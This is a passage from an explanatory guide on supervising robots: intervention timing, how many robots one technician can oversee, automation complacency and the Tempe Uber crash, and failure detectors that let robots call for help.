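$$T > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{stop}}$$

where $T$ is the time between the first visible sign and the harm, and the other terms are the times the supervisor needs to notice the sign and press the button, and the robot needs to stop. A tote that slips from a gripper one metre up hits the floor in 0.45 seconds, too quickly for anyone to react. A stack that leans a little further with each new tote may give her a minute. A remote supervisor has less time because the video arrives late. Even when $T$ is long enough on paper, people who watch a reliable machine for hours miss things. ("Making sure the supervisor can catch failures" deals with this.)

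If there is too little time to intervene once the robot is moving, the supervisor has to act beforehand, through step approval or direct control. This helps only if she can see the danger in advance. If a tote has a hairline crack that no camera shows, she will approve the grip and the tote will break. The owner then has to change the job, for example by using a gripper that supports the tote from below.

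The fifth answer determines how many failures the supervision has to catch. If testing has shown that fewer than a share $p_U$ of jobs would end in a given kind of harm without supervision, and the supervision prevents a share $c$ of those cases, the robot may work at that level when

$$p_U\,(1-c) \le L$$

where $L$ is the acceptance limit.

Suppose the limit for damaged goods is one tote in 5,000, and a trial of 2,995 totes without damage has shown that the unsupervised robot would damage fewer than one in 1,000. This evidence doesn't yet support relying on review afterwards, which happens too late to prevent the damage. Help on request is enough if a monitor detects trouble and the robot stops and calls for help in time to prevent at least 80% of the damage. Engineers can test this by provoking failures. If the monitor prevents damage in all 14 of 14 tests, they can claim a prevention rate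 above 80% with 95% confidence, provided that the provoked failures resemble real ones. The combined claim, that the robot with its monitor meets the limit, has a slightly lower confidence of at least 90%, because either the trial's damage rate or the monitor's prevention rate could be wrong.

A new robot has no verified rate, so $p_U$ is close to 1 and the supervision has to catch nearly everything. This is the main reason to start a robot under closer supervision than it is likely to need later.

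### Totes, tools and tissue

The same questions lead to very different answers for three jobs.

| | Moving totes | Handing a tool to a person | Cutting soft tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst failure | Broken goods | A cut hand | Death |
| Can someone undo it? | Usually, at a known cost | No | Often not |
| Time to react | Minutes after a jam, none after a slip | A fraction of a second | A fraction of a second |
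| Who or what can see it coming? | A sensor on the second conveyor | The person taking the tool | The surgeon, unless blood hides the view |
| Verified failure rate | Up to 3 interventions per 100 totes | Far too high in the BERT 2 trial | None that would support unsupervised use |
| Level | Help on request | Step approval by the receiver | Direct control |

The tote robot's monitor can be simple. It calls the technician if a light beam on the second conveyor doesn't register a tote within 90 seconds of the last one. The call comes too late to save a dropped tote, but it keeps the drop from going unnoticed until evening. Nobody has to watch the robot, because it can wait for help without making anything worse.

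The best supervisor of a handover is the person taking the tool, because she can see the blade and feel whether her grip is firm. A remote supervisor can't feel her grip. The robot should hold the tool still, handle first, and treat her pull as approval to let go. But this relies on the robot reading the pull correctly, which the humanoid BERT 2 sometimes failed to do. With a knife, it would be better to avoid the handover. If the robot puts the knife in a holder on the bench and the person picks it up after the arm has withdrawn, the worst failure is a knife in the wrong place, so help on request is enough supervision.

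Surgery leaves the least room for error. An instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second would reach a blood vessel three millimetres away in 0.3 seconds, before a surgeon could see the mistake and press a stop button. Approving a plan in advance gives limited protection, because soft tissue shifts when cut or pulled. With the widely used da Vinci robots, the surgeon steers the instruments from a console throughout the operation.

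Bone allows a lower level of supervision because surgeons can hold it still. With ROBODOC, a robot used in hip replacements since the 1990s, the surgeon uses a scan to plan the cavity for the implant. The robot then mills the cavity while the surgeon watches with a stop button within reach. This combines step approval with continuous watching.

Learned controllers may eventually change how much supervision robots need when operating on soft tissue. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their SRT-H system had carried out the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, without human help or a failure. After only eight successes, the true failure rate could still be 31%. Dead tissue also doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, so the trial left out some of the conditions that make the operation dangerous.

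### Different levels for different steps

The tote robot as a whole doesn't need a single level. One site might use four:

- Ordinary totes go across with help on request.
- Totes marked as glass need step approval for the grip. If they make up one tote in 50, this takes the technician about six seconds an hour.
- After a jam, the technician moves the arm clear under direct control before she restarts it.
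- Empty totes follow a fixed path at night, and someone reviews the records in the morning.

This arrangement puts her attention where a failure would be expensive, but it depends on packers marking the totes that hold glass. If a packer forgets the mark, the tote goes across as an ordinary one, so the owner should include unmarked totes of glass in the tests.

Changing levels also carries risks. A supervisor may believe that the robot is waiting for her approval when it is about to move by itself. If her hand controllers are in a different position from the robot's arm when she takes over by teleoperation, the arm can jerk as it moves to match them. The robot should show its current level clearly and not follow the controllers until the two positions agree. A robot that changes levels many times an hour will also confuse people more than one that follows two or three fixed rules.

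### Whether supervision is a passing stage

Erik Nieves, co-founder of Plus One Robotics, thinks robots will always need people because new situations will keep arising and someone has to be accountable for the outcome. His Texas company sells remote supervision, with staff who help picking arms when they get stuck, so it would benefit financially if robots always needed people.

Several humanoid makers take the opposite view, that each intervention can become training data and make the next one less likely. In 2025, 1X announced that its staff could steer its home robot, NEO, through chores it hadn't learned, and that the recordings would help to train it. The same year, Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of the robot-software company Physical Intelligence, gave a median estimate of about five years until robots can run a household largely by themselves. These companies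 also have a financial interest in their view, because their value depends on investors believing that the labour cost will disappear.

A small model shows where they disagree. Let $u_t$ be the share of totes that the robot can't handle in week $t$. Each week, retraining removes a fraction $\ell$ of the remaining problems, and changes in the work add new ones that affect a share $a$ of totes:

$$u_{t+1} = (1-\ell)\,u_t + a \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad u^* = \frac{a}{\ell}$$

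If each week retraining removes 20% of the problems and new packaging adds 0.2 percentage points, the robot ends up needing help on 1% of totes, or about once every 100 minutes. Training on interventions has worked, but the robot still needs help regularly. Nieves is in effect betting that $a$ will stay well above zero, while the humanoid makers are betting that $\ell$ will become so large that the remaining problems no longer matter.

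The record of picking arms partly supports Nieves. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, companies that trained arms on months of recorded grasps between 2015 and 2022 reached 99% success, and some reached 99.99%, or a hundred times fewer failures. But the success rate fell again with each unfamiliar item. Most employees weren't replaced. They prepared goods for the robots, dealt with what came out, or became technicians.

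There is also good evidence that robots learn from human interventions. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that it had trained a controller called π*0.6 on the controller's own attempts and on corrections by people who took over when it made mistakes. In the company's own tests, output more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso. Some factories need a much larger reduction in failures, such as from one in 20 to one in 5,000, which takes about eight halvings.

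The later halvings may be slower because a robot that fails less often produces fewer examples to learn from. At 60 totes an hour, the maker gets three corrections an hour from a robot that fails on one tote in 20, but only one every 83 hours from a robot that fails on one in 5,000. A fleet of 100 robots would still supply more than one an hour, so companies with many similar robots have the best chance of continuing to improve them. Their robots will also handle more kinds of goods, which raises $a$.

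Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that the recordings contain what humanoids need. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human hands depend on a rich sense of touch, which today's training data largely leave out. If he is right, no number of corrections of the same kind will produce a dexterous robot. He also advises people to stay at least three metres away from full-sized walking robots because of the energy in a fall. Brooks has a competing interest because his company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. His argument is stronger for tasks such as threading a screw than for manual work in general, since Physical Intelligence's robots folded laundry and made coffee with cameras and simple two-fingered grippers.

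Driverless taxis suggest that the dispute may end with other robots needing help on request but not continuous watching. Waymo once had a person in the driver's seat who watched the road continuously. It now runs cars with nobody in them, though they still sometimes request help from a person, as the San Francisco power cut showed. Dark factories reached a similar point without any learning, because their engineers removed nearly all variation and so brought $a$ close to zero. Even there, the robots stop at scheduled times so that a person can make repairs.

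An employer can be responsible for a robot that works alone all night, just as it is responsible for a lift, so accountability doesn't require anyone to watch the robot. It does require someone to read the records and have the authority to stop the robot, which is a reason to make reviewing the work afterwards a permanent minimum.

Public opinion may keep closer supervision in place longer than failure rates justify. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 American adults in 2017, 87% favoured requiring every driverless car to have a person in the driver's seat who could take over in an emergency. About half said they would feel better about a robot carer for older people if a human operator could monitor it remotely at all times. Few respondents could have ridden in a driverless car by then, and the questions did not mention what the extra person would cost. People in several American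 cities now pay to ride in cars with an empty driver's seat, so the wish for a human monitor may weaken with experience, though it may last longer for robots that lift frail people out of bed.

A buyer doesn't have to settle the dispute, but should budget for help on request throughout the robot's working life and treat any further saving as a bonus. The contract can also give the supplier a reason to reduce interventions by setting a price for each correctly delivered tote, with help included. A supplier that charges for each intervention earns more when the robot gets stuck.

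## Working out how many robots one person can supervise

Help on request is affordable only if several robots share a supervisor, because a technician who watches one tote robot full time costs far more than the robot saves. The number of robots she can supervise depends mainly on how long each one runs before it needs her and how long she takes to get it working again.

### Neglect time, interaction time and the ceiling

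*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the average time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. It defines interaction time as the average time a person needs to bring the robot back to its best performance.

A jam stops the tote robot completely, so its neglect time is the average running time between jams, and its interaction time is the two minutes the technician spends on each one. Other robots' performance declines gradually. For example, a robot searching a building may take a wrong turn and move further from its goal. Its owner has to choose the lowest acceptable performance, and a higher minimum shortens the neglect time because someone has to step in sooner.

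Suppose a tote robot runs for 20 minutes between jams. In that time, the technician can clear ten jams on other robots. She can therefore look after those ten and the original one, which makes 11. In general, the ceiling is

$$N_{\max} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

where $NT$ is the neglect time and $IT$ the interaction time. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two of the paper's authors, had earlier called this number "fan-out". At one tote a minute and two minutes a call, it depends on the failure rate as follows:

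| Totes that fail | Neglect time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 minutes | 6 robots |
| 5% | 20 minutes | 11 robots |
| 0.1% | 1,000 minutes | 501 robots |

With the maximum of 11 robots, the technician has no spare time, because each robot takes two minutes of her time out of every 22. This works only if each robot jams just as she finishes with the one before.

For a team of different robots, Crandall and colleagues check each robot separately. Robot $i$ must be able to wait while the person helps all the others once:

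$$NT_i \ge \sum_{j \ne i} IT_j$$

The team fails this check if the technician looks after three tote robots and a machine that can run for only five minutes without help. Helping the three tote robots takes six minutes, so the other machine stops before the technician can get to it.

### How to measure the two times

The owner of the tote robot can get the neglect time from a trial by dividing the running time by the number of stops. The interaction time is harder to measure because a trial may understate it. The technician may have nothing else to do during the trial, so she sees the strap get caught and already knows what to free when the arm stops. On an ordinary day, she would come from another job and have to work out what had happened before she could fix it.

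The secondary-task method deals with this by giving the person other work. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, explain that researchers need to observe a robot both while someone helps it and while that person's attention is elsewhere. They vary how long the other work lasts, and record how far the robot's performance falls during it and how quickly it recovers once the person returns.

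In the 2005 paper's first experiment, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished helping a robot, the software made that robot unavailable for a set time, between five seconds and a minute, and gave the student a second robot or some arithmetic. After 30 seconds without help, robots that followed a series of marked points still worked at about 40% of capacity, while those that received an instruction for only the next junction had almost stopped making progress.

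The researchers repeated the test with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris between interventions. The robot that followed marked points again performed better when neglected, but its advantage was smaller because its estimate of its own position was often wrong. A site should therefore measure both times on its own floor, with its staff doing their usual work. A technician who normally repairs conveyors, for example, should be repairing one when the robot needs help.

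Crandall and colleagues also checked whether measurements from one group of people could predict how another group would manage three simulated robots. The predicted times were close in simple mazes, but some teams finished much sooner than predicted in harder ones because people left robots waiting in different areas until a target appeared nearby. The method still ranked the combinations of robots almost correctly, though the test used only three robots, far fewer than 50 or 501.

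### Switching from one robot to the next

The two minutes for a jam may not include the time to walk to the robot and understand the problem. If these add a minute, the interaction time is three minutes and the ceiling at 5% failures drops from 11 robots to seven. At 0.1% it drops from 501 to 334, and a technician with that many robots would probably have much further to walk.

A remote supervisor doesn't have to walk to the robot, but she still needs time to understand an unfamiliar scene. Crandall and Goodrich give the extreme example of an interface that describes the obstacles around a robot in text, so the operator has to read the description and imagine the scene before she can act. A camera image with the failed grip marked on it would save her much of that time.

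### A simple queue

Even with no time lost to switching, calls sometimes coincide and a robot has to wait. At 5% failures, each robot calls about three times an hour and takes up about a tenth of the technician's time. If the calls come at random and their lengths vary around two minutes, with many short calls and a few long ones, the average wait before she starts work on a robot is roughly

$$W = IT \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

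where $\rho$ is the share of her time that the calls take. Five robots take half her time, so the average wait is two minutes. Eight take four fifths of it, and the wait rises to eight minutes. Adding three robots has quadrupled the wait.

This formula overstates the waits because it assumes that all the robots keep running and making new calls. If eight robots really waited eight minutes for each two-minute repair, about four of them would be stopped at any moment, and stopped robots make no new calls. A better calculation counts only the running robots. With $N$ robots, the probability that exactly $k$ are stopped is then proportional to

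$$\frac{N!}{(N-k)!}\left(\frac{IT}{NT}\right)^k$$

| Robots | Average wait, simple formula | Average wait, better calculation | Robots running on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 4.4 |
| 8 | 8 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 6.6 |
| 11 | Grows without limit | 4.3 minutes | 8.4 |

The simple formula is useful as a cautious first estimate. Under the better formula, going from eight robots to the ceiling of 11 adds fewer than two running robots, so each of the last three contributes only about 35 totes an hour. The owner has to weigh that against the cost per tote.

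With 501 robots that each fail on one tote in 1,000, about 18 would be stopped at any time, and each of those would wait more than half an hour for help. The site would lose only 4% of its output, which may be acceptable for totes.

### One fault, many calls

Both calculations assume that the robots jam independently. If a network failure stops eight tote robots at once, the last one waits 14 minutes for the technician. If it stops 501, the last one waits nearly 17 hours. Very reliable robots make this problem worse, because their low average failure rate gives the owner a reason to employ very few people.

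This happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed the remote staff who help Waymo's cars. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, the cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand.

Stopped robots can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stranded cars were blocking others, so helpers might have had to free them in a particular order. The same can happen in a warehouse aisle when one stuck vehicle traps five behind it. Helpers who answer calls in the order they arrive could then waste time on vehicles that are still blocked.

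Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for such failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A warehouse could train packers to clear simple jams, since they may have nothing to pack when a shared fault stops the robots. It should also rehearse by stopping every robot at once and timing how long the staff take to restart them.

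### When waiting becomes dangerous

Waiting for a person wastes only time and output if the situation stays safe until they arrive. The tote robot can safely wait two minutes or two hours for a technician because a stopped arm in a closed cell harms nobody. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit can't safely wait, and neither could some robotaxis. GSMinfo says one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes during the power cut. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that others stopped in traffic in Wuhan in March 2026, and that some passengers remained inside for up to 90 minutes.

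When there is a deadline, the figure to check is how often waits exceed it, not the average wait. Suppose the eight robots were humanoids that freeze while holding a crate and can stay upright for ten minutes on a reserve battery. Their average wait would be 2.2 minutes, but about one call in 29 would go unanswered for more than ten minutes. With roughly 20 calls an hour, this would happen about every hour and a half. With five robots, it would still happen about once every ten hours.

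More staff would reduce this risk, but it is better for the robot to reach a safe state before it calls, for example by putting down the crate and crouching. Several driverless-vehicle companies described a similar approach in letters to US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026) requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers their requests, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people or reduce the number of cars available. A warehouse can similarly pause a few robots before the queue gets too long.

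### Published ratios of robots to people

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that factories have about 20 programmed robots for each technician, or 12 to 15 in demanding settings. Their figures count technicians who must be on site, but not the engineers who program the robots or the workers who supply them with parts. They also don't measure how many robots a technician *could* handle, because a factory that loses thousands of dollars a minute when a line stops has good reason to employ enough technicians that one is usually free.

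The best-known claim about how many parcel-picking arms one person can supervise comes from Plus One Robotics, a supplier of remote supervision. Its chief technology officer, Edwards (August 2026), wrote in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* that one person can supervise "50 or more robots at once", but gave no data. His co-founder, Erik Nieves, told Robotics 24/7 in April 2024 that a remote intervention usually takes about six seconds and that the arms must manage at least 25 cycles a minute, but he did not say how many arms one person can supervise.

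Nieves's figures show what Edwards's claim would require. For one person to be able to supervise at most 50 arms, each arm must run for 49 times six seconds, or nearly five minutes, between calls for help, which is about 120 picks. For the helper to be busy only half the time, each arm could call on no more than about one pick in 250. That rate is plausible for ordinary parcels, but neither man says how often the arms call.

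The claim of 50 also leaves out people on site. When one of the company's arms lifts two parcels by mistake, the conveyor can carry them backwards into a reject bin, where an employee sorts them by hand. Other stops need a person at the arm. Stops with early picking arms took six minutes to clear. If one stop in 50 took that long and the rest took six seconds, the average human time per stop would more than double.

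The highest figure is for delivery robots in hotels and similar places. Michael Sayre, head of the remote-help company Cognicept, said around 2019 that it would take 300 to 500 of them to keep one person fully occupied, according to *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop* in Communications of the ACM. He was estimating workload, and his company had not achieved that ratio. Cognicept then had 14 remote operators, and its first customer had 60 hotel robots. The figure excludes the work of hotel staff, who had to retrieve one robot after a guest took it to his room.

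In a letter to Markey dated 17 February 2026, Waymo said that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for more than 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The 70 include the specialists who respond to collisions, according to Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). But the 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including any cars that were charging or under repair. Waymo withheld its official ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

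Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that these numbers prove the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasts them with an earlier Chinese rule that required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. The numbers do rule out people secretly steering the whole fleet. However, 70 agents on duty all week could spend up to about 106 seconds on each of the week's 400,000 paid trips. Since Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds, the numbers are consistent with several requests per trip or almost none.

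Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request help, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without this figure, outsiders can't calculate a neglect time for any of these fleets. Waymo argues that the raw number would be a poor measure of its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers. Waymo could address this problem by publishing the number of requests that agents resolve.

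Waymo's count of 70 also excludes its mechanics, cleaners and roadside crews. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company uses its own roadside team and local towing firms but would not say how often they go out. In at least six cases over a few months, police officers or firefighters had to move a stuck car. According to GSMinfo, Cummings puts the average time to resolve a stoppage involving city services at about 20 minutes, which is as much human time as 200 six-second calls.

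A site must also employ more people than it has on duty at any one time. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, even before allowing for holidays and illness. If one technician at a time looks after eight tote robots day and night, the site needs at least five technicians, which is fewer than two robots per technician. They would have about a third of their time on shift free for other work, provided they can drop it when a robot needs help.

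## Making sure the supervisor can catch failures

Technicians can fail to catch problems even when each supervises a sensible number of robots. They may be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong, notice it too late, or have forgotten what to do. Lapses of attention and forgotten skills become more likely as the robots get better.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* explains that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then has to notice when the automatic system goes wrong and take over, which is harder than the work they did before. They learned that earlier work by doing it all day, but now get little practice at it.

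As a supervisor's manual skill fades, her timing goes first. She overshoots when she changes a setting and has to correct herself, where a practised operator would need only a few smooth actions. She then can't tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from her own overshooting. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process when she responds to an alarm, because she has had no time to build one. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening.

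Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her final irony is that operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training. With the tote robot, a technician who clears three jams an hour gets 24 chances to practise in an eight-hour shift. If the robot fails on only one tote in 5,000, the technician gets one chance every ten shifts. Later researchers called this the "automation conundrum", according to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of displays that show what an automated system is doing.

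The argument matters much less for simple repairs, such as freeing a strap, than when the supervisor has to take over a humanoid by teleoperation while it is holding a crate.

### Experiments on attention and taking over

Rare targets are easy to miss even when people are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

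Waiting also slows people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people watched a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes and judged whether each significant change followed a rule. These changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people reacted more slowly after longer gaps. The group was small and young, and even the longest gap was short compared with the waits on a quiet night shift. A robot's supervisor might therefore do worse, but the experiment can't show by how much.

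A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that with more automation, people had less work and performed better in routine operation, but understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided what to do. For the others, the software resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, it missed six of the 30 conflicts. Students who had been making the decisions resolved the missed conflicts faster.

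Over-reliance is less well understood than these results suggest. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people reacted more slowly to conflicts the automation missed after their trust in it had risen. But in the 2025 experiment, people caught more of these conflicts when their trust was above their own average, so telling supervisors to trust the robot less is not a dependable remedy. People also missed more conflicts when they were tired or had a heavy workload, both of which employers can address.

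Experiments show that people benefit from handing work over to robots. *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Krishnan and Li, 2023) had 13 people use a remote robot arm to sort three objects into boxes. They used manual, shared and supervisory control. In shared control, the person moved the arm close to the object and the robot did the precise gripping and placing. In supervisory control, the robot did everything unless the person stepped in.

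| With reliable automation | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the task | 116 seconds | 83 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Share of time looking at the relevant parts of the screen | 71% | 63% | 48% |

The researchers then planted one to three errors among the robot's six actions, such as reaching for the wrong object or missing a grip. Out of 78 attempts with each method, five failed under shared control and seven under supervisory control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If errors were occasional, 12 of the 13 people would prefer supervisory control. If errors were frequent, five would still prefer it and five would rather steer the arm themselves.

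The experiment gives little evidence that shared control helps people catch more errors, although some participants felt that it did. It also couldn't test Bainbridge's main worry, because people who see an error in every attempt have good reason to stay alert.

A better view doesn't necessarily help people catch more errors either. In *Active Telepresence Assistance for Supervisory Control*, Valiton, Baez and colleagues had 14 people answer sums aloud while approving or rejecting each action of a humanoid robot that was sorting cups. Each trial contained 11 to 15 planted errors. When software moved the robot's hand camera to a good viewpoint, people decided faster but were not significantly better at detecting errors.

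### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch it and take over if necessary. Road speeds and distances don't apply to a warehouse, but the case shows in detail how continuous watching can fail.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

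Uber had designed the software to wait one second at that point before braking, partly to avoid braking hard for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. The company had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests, because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. So the operator was the only protection during that second.

She had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time. But this operator had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

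Uber had rules against this. Operators had to keep their hands just above the wheel and could not use a phone. Cameras filmed them, but managers rarely watched the recordings, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months up to February 2018. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet.

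The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and report to a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

A gaze camera can detect a person who looks at her phone, but not necessarily one who looks at the road while thinking about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) links such unrelated thoughts to people's difficulty in taking back control from automation. So a site that relies on a gaze camera still needs to test whether its supervisors react to failures.

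### How long an intervention takes

The earlier condition for continuous watching counted the time to notice, act and stop. For a remote supervisor, it also has to count the time to understand and decide, and the network delay:

$$T > d_v + t_n + t_u + t_d + t_a + d_c + t_s$$

Here $T$ is again the time between the first visible sign and the harm, $d_v$ is the video delay, and $d_c$ is the delay of her command. The other terms are the times to notice ($t_n$), understand ($t_u$), decide ($t_d$), act ($t_a$) and stop the machine ($t_s$).

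Suppose that in one case a load slips from a gripper two metres above the floor. In another, the tote robot puts a tote on the conveyor the wrong way round, 30 metres from the packers, and the belt moves at 0.3 m/s. With assumed but plausible times:

| | Falling load | Misplaced tote |
|---|---|---|
| Video delay | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Notice | 0.5 s | 30 s |
| Understand | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Decide | 0.3 s | 5 s |
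| Act | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Command delay | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Machine stops | 0.4 s | 1 s |
| **Total needed** | **2.2 s** | **48.3 s** |
| **Time available** | **0.64 s** | **100 s** |

The load would have to fall about 24 metres to give the supervisor enough time, and stopping the arm wouldn't catch it anyway. A faster network would save at most 0.3 seconds. Bainbridge says the response to failures that develop within a few seconds must be automatic and reliable, "whatever the investment needed". She says nobody should build the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Here the site can at least keep the floor below the load empty.

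The supervisor can take 30 seconds to notice the misplaced tote and still have more than 50 seconds to spare. But if she is also helping other robots, a two-minute queue would use up all of that time. If the conveyor stopped when a sensor detected a misplaced tote, she could respond whenever she was free.

The owner should base the calculation on slow responses rather than average ones. In Tempe, a single glance lasted about five seconds. Network delay also varies. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 30 centimetres during a 0.3-second delay, but two metres if the connection stalls for two seconds. A teleoperated robot should therefore slow down or stop by itself when the delay grows.

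### Robots that call for help

People are poor at watching for rare failures, so it makes sense to have software watch for them. Some detectors are very simple, such as the light beam on the tote robot's second conveyor. Failures of a learned controller are often harder to sense, so researchers have developed detectors that score how likely the current attempt is to fail.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that compares the controller's successive plans. If the plans change erratically, the controller is probably failing. This check can't detect failures in which the plans are consistent but wrong, so a second model uses camera images to assess whether the task is progressing. Together, the two checks caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

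Another method, *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025), trains a small network on recordings of successful and failed attempts to predict failure from the controller's internal calculations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) needs only recordings of successes and flags attempts that differ from them. This is useful when people have deleted the recordings of failures, as Fernando Flores does when he spills coffee. But an unusual attempt can still succeed, so a new colour of tote might trigger a false alarm.

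Someone still has to choose the score at which the robot calls for help. A method called conformal prediction does this with a known limit on false alarms. Suppose engineers record the highest score during each of nine successful totes:

$$2,\;3,\;4,\;5,\;6,\;8,\;9,\;11,\;15$$

They are willing to accept a false alarm on 20% of good totes, so they set the threshold at 11, the eighth-lowest score. If the next good tote comes from the same mix, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It exceeds 11 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 20%. In general, with $n$ successful totes and an accepted false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

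$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 successful totes, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999, or nearly 17 hours of work.

This calculation limits false alarms but not misses, so a detector that gave random scores would satisfy it and still be useless. To limit misses in the same way, engineers need scores from failed totes. With 19 failures, they could set the threshold just below the lowest score, and the next failure would go undetected with a probability of at most 5%. But a robot that fails once in 1,000 totes takes about 317 hours to produce 19 failures. Engineers can provoke failures to save time, though the limit then covers only failures like the ones they provoked. Neither limit still holds if the totes, the lighting or the controller changes.

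The same method can help a robot decide when to ask a question. In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues had a language model list possible next steps and used conformal prediction to discard the unlikely ones. The robot took the remaining step if there was only one and asked a person if there were several. If a user told it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there was a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot could ask which one the user meant.

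### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. If a share $p$ of totes fail, and the detector catches a share $d$ of failures and raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of good totes, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Take a detector that catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm on 1% of good totes. Over 100,000 totes:

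| Failure rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4,500 | 950 | 500 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 10 | 8% |

With the same detector in both rows, most alarms are real before the robot improves fifty-fold, and only about one in 12 is real afterward. A supervisor of 20 of the improved robots would get about 13 alarms an hour, one of them real. Checking them would take her about two minutes an hour if she can glance at a picture for ten seconds each time, or 26 minutes if she has to walk over and spend two minutes at each robot. She may also start to dismiss alarms without looking, and the site would then catch less than the 90% of failures that the detector flags.

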